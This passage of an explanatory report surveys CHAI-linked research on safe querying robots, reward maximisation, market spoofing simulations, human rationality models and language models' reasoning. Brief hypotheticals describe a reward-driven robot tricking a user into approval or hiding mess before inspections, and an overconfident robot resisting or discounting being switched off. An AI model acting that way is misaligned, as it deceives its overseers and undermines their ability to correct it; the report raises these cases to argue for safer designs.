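Suppose the robot can ask about one item. Its safe route takes 10 minutes, crossing the carpet takes 4, and moving a box out of the way takes 6. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off-limits but it could have moved the box. It then takes 10 minutes instead of 6, a regret of 4. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box must stay put but it could have crossed the carpet, a regret of 10 − 4 = 6. It should therefore ask about the carpet. The calculation needs no probabilities, which suits a robot that has just arrived in an unfamiliar building.

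Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Like an exhaustive search, their algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible worst-case regret, but it scaled much better. A greedy method adapted from earlier research did almost as well when the question covered few carpets, but did worse by comparison as the number grew. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. Once it could ask about nearly everything, even random questions worked well.

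Larger problems would need shortcuts, because the number of plans to consider can double with each relevant item. With shortcuts, the robot may ask a less useful question, but it remains just as safe because it still changes nothing without permission.

The 2018 algorithm needs a safe route to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with a robot that starts without one. The robot has an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change, and it asks about one item at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists.

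In one of their examples, put in household terms, a robot can take two routes through the same door. One route also dirties a carpet, and the other moves a box. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user allowing the door and 0.6 each to the carpet and the box. Asking about the door first takes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. An obvious alternative is to pick the most promising route and ask first about the item on it that the user is most likely to allow, here the carpet or the box, but that takes 2.24 questions on average.

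The 2020 method looks for questions like the one about the door, which make progress toward both possible conclusions. In grids with 10 to 14 carpets, two versions of it asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, and the new methods were much faster.

Both papers assume that someone has given the robot a complete list of things that might matter. But a user may agree to an open door without thinking of the cat, which Zhang and colleagues note could escape. The robot is also unsure only about which side effects people mind, and is certain that they want the switch off. The papers therefore go only part of the way from Russell's standard model to an assistance game.

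Of the Michigan papers, these two have the firmest tie to CHAI. Their acknowledgments list the US Air Force and a grant from "the Open Philanthropy Project to the Center for Human-Compatible AI", so at least some of the center's grant money supported research at Michigan.

### Is reward enough?

Singh also co-wrote an article that looks like a defense of the approach Russell wants to replace. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as ways of maximizing reward. A squirrel trying only to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff so that others don't steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to handle utensils, follow conversations to predict future mess, and encourage young children to make less of it. On this view, researchers don't need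 separate objectives for language and memory, because a single reward in a rich enough environment would produce both.

Their main example is AlphaZero, a program trained to play board games with winning as its only reward. Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defense.

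Russell could accept most of this, because the article is about where abilities come from and he worries about what a capable machine will do with them. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. If so, a machine's competence is no evidence that its objective is good, which supports Russell's argument. His example in CHAI's 2020 report is social media, where systems built to maximize "engagement" choose what billions of people see and, he argues, have pushed them toward extremes.

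The two sides do disagree about what to build. Silver and colleagues suggest that powerful reinforcement learning agents could be a solution to artificial general intelligence. In their framework, the environment gives the agent a numerical reward at every step, whereas in an assistance game the robot has to infer the reward from what people do.

The difference matters even when the reward comes from people, which the article allows for. If a user's thumbs-up is the reward, a robot succeeds by tricking her into giving one. In an assistance game, the thumbs-up is only evidence of what she wants, so a robot gains nothing from one it knows it got by trickery. The article's kitchen robot has the same weakness as the robot rewarded with thumbs-ups. According to a footnote, a person could judge cleanliness by occasional inspection, which would give the robot a reason to hide the mess before inspections.

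CHAI's inverse reward design still uses rewards, but the robot, as Russell describes it, treats the reward function people wrote as partial evidence of the one they meant. The written function is probably about right in the situations they had in mind and less reliable elsewhere, so the robot is cautious in unfamiliar ones. Russell also calls the new model strictly more general than the standard one, and players in an assistance game still maximize a payoff. So reward may be enough to produce intelligence even if giving a machine a fixed, known reward is a mistake. Russell's warning about fixed rewards matters more if Silver and colleagues are close to right that reward is enough.

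His objection predates the article. One published response, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), disputes that a single number is sufficient. The original article partly anticipated this by pointing out that one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. It can, but somebody still has to choose the weights, just as somebody has to choose the numbers in Halpern's formula for blame.

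CHAI lists *Reward is enough* under the foundations of rational agency. The listing only weakly connects the paper to CHAI, and it doesn't mean that Russell endorsed the paper's conclusion.

### Solving a market by simulation

Wellman's work starts from a different problem, which is that even if every machine does what its owner wants, the owners may want to take advantage of one another. Russell described unanalyzed interactions among independent AI systems as a major and understudied source of risk, and planned to make them a significant part of CHAI's research.

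Traders who respond to one another's strategies are playing a game, but a realistic market is too complicated to solve with algebra. Wellman's group uses empirical game-theoretic analysis, which relies on simulation:

1. Choose a small set of trading strategies.
2. Simulate the market many times for each combination of strategies.
3. Average the results to estimate what each strategy earns in each combination.
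4. Find the equilibria, where no trader can gain by switching strategy alone.
5. Add strategies that might do better, and repeat.

Suppose two traders can each trade honestly or spoof, which means placing fake orders to mislead others. The simulations give these payoffs:

| A trader's payoff | Other trader is honest | Other trader spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| Trades honestly | 10 | 7 |
| Spoofs | 12 | 8 |

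Each trader earns more by spoofing whatever the other does, getting 12 instead of 10 if the other doesn't spoof and 8 instead of 7 if the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to spoof and earn 8 each, although both would earn 10 if neither spoofed.

If the researchers added a third strategy that ignores other people's orders and earns 9 against a spoofer, either trader would switch to it. Spoofing by both would no longer be an equilibrium, and the researchers would have to simulate the remaining strategy pairs and solve the game again. They can also use the table to test a rule, such as a penalty of 3 for each spoofer. In the original game, this would cut the payoffs from spoofing to 9 and 5, making honesty the better choice in both columns, so nobody would spoof or pay the penalty.

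An equilibrium found this way may no longer hold if players can use a strategy that the analysis left out. The number of simulations also grows quickly, since 20 interchangeable traders choosing among five strategies can form 10,626 combinations. Several of Wellman's papers on CHAI's list are about the method itself, including how to approximate games with many players and how to decide which strategies to explore next.

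### Fake orders

The group's main study of spoofing is *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), with Wellman as senior author. An order book is the public list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A spoofer who wants to sell at a high price can fill it with fake offers to buy, wait for others to conclude that demand is rising, sell to them, and cancel the fake offers.

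The simulated market has one security, whose underlying value changes at random but tends to return to its average. If the average is 100, the value is now 120 and the reversion rate is 0.1, the expected next value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 120 = 118. Each trader sees only a noisy estimate of the underlying value and also has private reasons to want more or less of the security. "Zero intelligence" traders ignore the order book, while the others use it to learn which prices are likely to lead to a trade.

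The price of a trade doesn't affect the two traders' combined gain. If the security is privately worth 5 to the buyer and 2 to the seller, on top of its common value, the trade creates a gain of 3, and the price only determines how they split it. Spoofing hurts ordinary traders as a group when it prevents such trades, moves the security to traders who value it less, or lets the spoofer take part of the gain.

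Without a spoofer, learning from the order book was an equilibrium choice in a range of markets. It made prices more accurate and left traders better off overall. But Wang and colleagues found that it also allowed even simple spoofing to push prices in the direction the spoofer wanted. When traders could adjust their strategies, fewer chose to learn from the book, but some still did, so spoofing continued to work. Traders kept some of the benefit of learning, but their total gains fell.

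Wang and colleagues compare spoofing to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a trained model err. A spoofer can't edit the model's inputs directly and has to place real orders that somebody might accept.

They tested two kinds of remedy for spoofing. In the first, the exchange hides the best few price levels on both sides of the book, which makes it harder to place convincing fake orders. A spoofer can send test orders to discover what is hidden, but in the simulations the effort and risk outweighed the gains. Honest traders also lose information, so hiding prices helps only in some markets. In the second, learning traders ignore the price levels where fake orders are most likely, or correct their own offers for the bias that spoofing causes.

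CHAI lists *Spoofing the limit order book* under multi-agent research, but the study's tie to the center is weak. The US government's record for the study names the National Science Foundation as its sponsor.

In later work from the group, *The Effect of Liquidity* (2024), Gu, Wang and colleagues tested two new spoofing strategies in simulated markets with different levels of liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price. Spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm to other traders in highly liquid markets. Wang and colleagues cite similar evidence from a real market. A study of individual accounts on the Korea Exchange found that spoofers usually chose volatile stocks in small companies whose management disclosed little.

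## What did Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo contribute, at Berkeley and then Princeton?

Griffiths and Lombrozo are psychologists who study the human side of the assistance game. A machine that infers people's preferences from their behavior needs an accurate model of how they think and choose. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket may enjoy the risk or misjudge the odds, and a machine trying to help her has to distinguish between the two.

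Princeton became part of the network in 2018, when Griffiths and Lombrozo moved there from Berkeley. CHAI doesn't call Princeton a branch in its reports, so the Princeton connection consists of these two professors and their co-authors.

### People who usually choose the better option

The usual model treats people as noisily rational. They tend to choose actions that are worth more to them, but not every time:

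P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing by the total over all available actions gives probabilities. The number β measures how rational the person is. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want soup or salad. She can reach for a pot or a bowl. Reaching for the pot is worth 2 to her if she wants soup and 1 if she wants salad. For the bowl, the values are reversed. She reaches for the pot. If β is 1, she would reach for it with probability e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 if she wanted soup and 0.27 if she wanted salad, so the robot should be 73% sure she wants soup. If β is 3, it should be 95% sure.

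Assuming too much rationality therefore makes the robot overconfident. If the owner's real β is 1, a robot that assumes 3 expects to be wrong about 5% of the time but is wrong 27% of the time. More evidence can make this worse. After she reaches for the pot twice, the robot is 99.8% sure she wants soup when it should be 88% sure. In the off-switch game, a robot this confident has little reason to wait for a human who makes mistakes.

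The formula also treats people's mistakes as random, which they often aren't. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), which Griffiths wrote with Mark Ho, recounts how psychologists began to document systematic departures from rational choice in the 1970s. More recent models are neural networks that learn from large collections of human decisions. A forward model predicts what someone will do given what she wants, and an inverse model infers what she wants from what she did, so an error in the first carries over into the second.

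Griffiths's general explanation for many of these departures is resource rationality, the theory that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. Suppose a woman choosing among forty insurance policies reads three and takes the best of those, although another would have cost $20 less. A robot using the simple formula may conclude that she was careless, or that she likes something about the more expensive policy. A robot using a resource-rational model would take into account that reading the other 37 would have taken her all evening, and might offer to read them for her.

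CHAI lists a 2019 article by Falk Lieder and Griffiths that sets out this approach, along with papers that use it to explain particular habits, such as staying too close to the first number one thinks of. Griffiths wrote or co-wrote well over half the papers in the list's section on bounded or imperfect rationality.

### A cook who teaches

The original solution to CIRL assumed a perfectly rational human who had settled on a joint strategy with the robot beforehand. Without that assumption, the robot has to guess what the human wants, the human has to guess what the robot has guessed, and so on without end.

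Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, got around this with a model of teaching that Griffiths had helped develop. A good teacher picks examples that will lead the learner to the right idea, and a learner who knows this can infer more from them. The solution is a pair of strategies, one for how the human acts and one for how the robot interprets her actions, each suited to the other. The human still follows the noisily rational formula, but the value of an action now includes how much it helps the robot to help her. She therefore teaches the robot only to the extent that teaching helps get dinner made.

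Their test used a simulated kitchen in which only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning never works out what she wants, but one that expects her to teach it infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it switches to soup.

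With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one this often:

| Simulated human | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Human teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the human's actions are mostly noise. These are also best-case figures, because the human was simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted.

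Another weakness, Fisac and colleagues point out, is that several pairs of strategies may fit together equally well. If a person has a red button and a blue button, pressing red to ask for the red object works, but so does pressing red to ask for the blue one, if the robot interprets it that way. People usually settle on the obvious convention, and a robot would have to do the same.

The paper acknowledges CHAI's support, so its tie to the center is firm. All ten authors were then at Berkeley.

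### Cooking with real people

A program that plays chess or Go can assume a perfect opponent, since an opponent's mistakes only help it. In a shared task, a partner's mistakes hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In each, the machine is designed to assume perfect play, but the human makes a mistake. The machine's payoff is then 7 instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, and 1 instead of the expected 8 in the cooperative game.

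They tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks earn 20 points for each three-onion soup they cook and serve. Game-playing programs often learn by playing against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained this way with one trained alongside an imitation of a human player. They recorded about 16 games by pairs of people in each of five kitchen layouts and built the imitation from roughly half of the recordings.

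A second imitation, built from the other half, served as the test partner. The self-taught agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with this partner. The agent trained with the human imitation did far better with the test partner.

Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data beat the self-taught ones in three layouts and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because real people learned to work around their partner's habits. In one kitchen, for instance, the self-taught agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the human was filling the bottom one.

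The imitation behaved rather erratically, so training with it might have prepared the agent for any kind of partner, whether or not the imitation resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training with a varied population of AI partners hadn't solved the problem. But they acknowledged that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) partly supports this. In a study with 25 users, an agent trained on a range of conventions scored higher in one layout than an expert human partner did.

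Training with partners who play differently may not be enough if they all have the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An existing agent added onions anyway and ruined the soup, so the paper proposes training with partners who have different preferences. The game has become a common test. *BCR-DRL* (2024) calls it a standardized benchmark and reuses the 2019 models that imitate human players.

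Griffiths and Ho were the Princeton members of the 2019 team, and the other five, including Abbeel and Dragan, were at Berkeley. The paper has a fairly strong tie to CHAI, which lists it. The team thanked CHAI's researchers for feedback and Open Philanthropy for funding.

### Helping several people at once

An assistance game usually has one human. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked what a helper, such as a robot deciding what to serve a family, should do for a group whose members want different things. They had participants choose drinks for other people and worked out which rule, or mixture of rules, best explained the choices.

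Suppose three people would get these values from four drinks:

| Drink | Ann | Ben | Cal | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | 12 | 2 | 2 | Maximax: make the happiest person as happy as possible |
| Juice | 10 | 9 | 1 | Maxsum: make the total as large as possible |
| Tea | 6 | 6 | 5 | Maximin: make the least happy person as happy as possible |
| Water | 4 | 4 | 4 | Inequality aversion: make the differences as small as possible |

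A helper could therefore know everyone's preferences perfectly and still not know what to serve. Maximin described the participants' choices best. A designer can learn from this what people approve of in a helper, but not whether maximin is right. People might also choose differently when more than a drink is at stake.

CHAI lists the paper and announced it in a 2020 notice, *Vael Gates and Professors Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths Publish*. Gates was one of the center's students, so it is reasonable to count the paper as CHAI's work even without evidence of funding.

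### How language models picture people

Language models learn about people from text, without anyone setting a value for β. Griffiths's group at Princeton has tested how accurately the models represent people.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 of these choices and already knew what share of people had picked each option. The models were two sizes of Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

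When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule (1 is perfect agreement), while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The predictions correlated with those choices at 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would do, its answers came closer to human behavior.

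They also tested the inverse problem by having the models compare 47 decisions, such as taking one candy over two others, and judge which showed the stronger liking for a particular item. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.97. Earlier research had found that people, too, treat others as almost perfectly rational when interpreting what they do. Because people make the same mistake as the models, human raters may well fail to notice it.

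Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, some to meet people's expectations and others to imitate their behavior. A machine that overestimates people's rationality when inferring their wishes makes the same error as one that assumes β is 3 when it is really 1.

The models in the study are now old, and later studies mostly examine how models make their own choices instead. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless told to do otherwise. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini avoided risk more than people did, while Claude and DeepSeek sought it out. Neither result shows whether current models still overestimate people's rationality.

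Training can bring a model closer to human choices. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), Griffiths's group trained a model to calculate expected values. Its internal representations predicted human choices best when probabilities and amounts appeared about as often in the exercises as they do in real life.

The study of gambles acknowledges the NOMIS Foundation and Microsoft, not CHAI, so it counts as work Griffiths did outside his CHAI role. It is indirectly linked to CHAI because its human data come from a collection first used in a 2019 paper by Griffiths, Russell and others, which CHAI lists.

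### Learning by thinking

Lombrozo studies explanation, including how people can learn something new by explaining things to themselves, without seeing any new evidence. Lombrozo calls this learning by thinking. In experiments by Lombrozo and Joseph Williams, people who had to explain why items belonged to a category were better at discovering broad, simple patterns. When the patterns had exceptions, though, explaining made people learn more slowly and make more mistakes, because it encouraged them to look for a rule even where none was reliable.

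Language models also produce new conclusions without new evidence when they write out their reasoning. Lombrozo drew this parallel in 2024. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Griffiths and Lombrozo, built on it by taking six tasks in which thinking in words makes people do worse and testing whether step-by-step reasoning also makes models do worse.

In three of the tasks it did:

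- **Hidden grammars.** The models saw 15 strings of letters that followed unstated rules and judged whether a new string did too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94% without reasoning. Guessing would give 50%.
- **Faces.** The models picked out a face they had just seen from five that fitted the same description. All six models did worse with reasoning, and GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51.2%.
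- **Rules with exceptions.** The models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature gave the right answer for eight of them, while the license plate identified each vehicle. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list without reasoning and 12.5 with it.

The vehicle task is based on Lombrozo's experiments, and the models failed in much the same way as people. GPT-4o with reasoning stopped improving at eight out of ten, as it would if it kept applying the rule and ignoring the plates. With explicit instructions to match license plates, the disadvantage disappeared.

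In the other three tasks, reasoning often helped or made little difference. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from about 53% to 94% on one set of sentences, probably because models were trained on far more formal logic than the people in the original experiment had read. Reasoning also mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, which is hard for people because they can't remember every feature. It had no clear effect on judging the tilt of a glass of water.

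So people's difficulties are a rough but useful guide to those of models. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from an earlier survey of step-by-step reasoning. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the survey, and none had as large an average drop in performance as theirs. The drop varied a lot between models. On the grammar task, it was only about two percentage points for the smaller Llama models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning.

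Newer models show similar patterns on other tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how models handle individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it when given one example, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some trick questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), the most relevant of these papers to CHAI, tested whether models can work out what other people believe and want. Models failed more often when their reasoning was long, and limiting its length helped.

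The effect can also be beneficial. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result by testing whether reasoning also disrupts the learned associations behind social bias, which it does in some cases. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), from Griffiths's group, argues more broadly for using psychology to decide where to look for such effects.

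*Mind Your Step* has the same funders as the study of gambles and doesn't acknowledge CHAI. Lombrozo's other papers are more clearly tied to the center, since CHAI lists many of them, mostly on explanation and moral judgment. In a 2022 paper, Kerem Oktar and Lombrozo found that people favor intuition over deliberation when they care about making an authentic choice. A robot that asks its owner to think carefully before answering may therefore get an answer she considers less authentic.

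### When the model of the person is wrong

A detailed model of people can mislead a machine in ways that a crude one can't. In the simulated kitchen, the robot concluded from the human's pause that she wanted soup. If she had paused because her phone rang, the robot would have misread the pause as a sign of what she wanted. In the *Overcooked* study, a planning program did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly different.

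A deeper problem is that behavior alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. A man who keeps putting off a medical appointment may be procrastinating, or he may not want to go. A machine with an elaborate theory of human bias could dismiss almost anything he does as a mistake, including switching the machine off.

One reply is that every such machine has some model of people, even if nobody wrote it down. The self-taught agents in *Overcooked* in effect assumed that their partner played like them. That assumption predicted real players badly, and even a crude imitation of a human predicted them better.

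Another reply is to keep several models and use the evidence to choose among them. Suppose the robot that saw its owner reach for the pot thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 3. It is then 84% sure of soup, not 95%. If she next reaches for the bowl, the robot becomes 81% sure that β is 1, because a less rational person is more likely to be inconsistent. Carroll and colleagues propose something similar for *Overcooked*, and add that no single model need be accurate if together the models cover what people might do.

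This only works if one of the models is close to the truth. If the owner has a habit that none of the models includes, the robot will mistake it for a preference, and further observation may only make the robot more confident in that mistake. CHAI lists work by Dragan and others on measuring when none of a robot's candidate explanations fits what a person is doing. A robot could at least use that measure to decide when to stop and ask.
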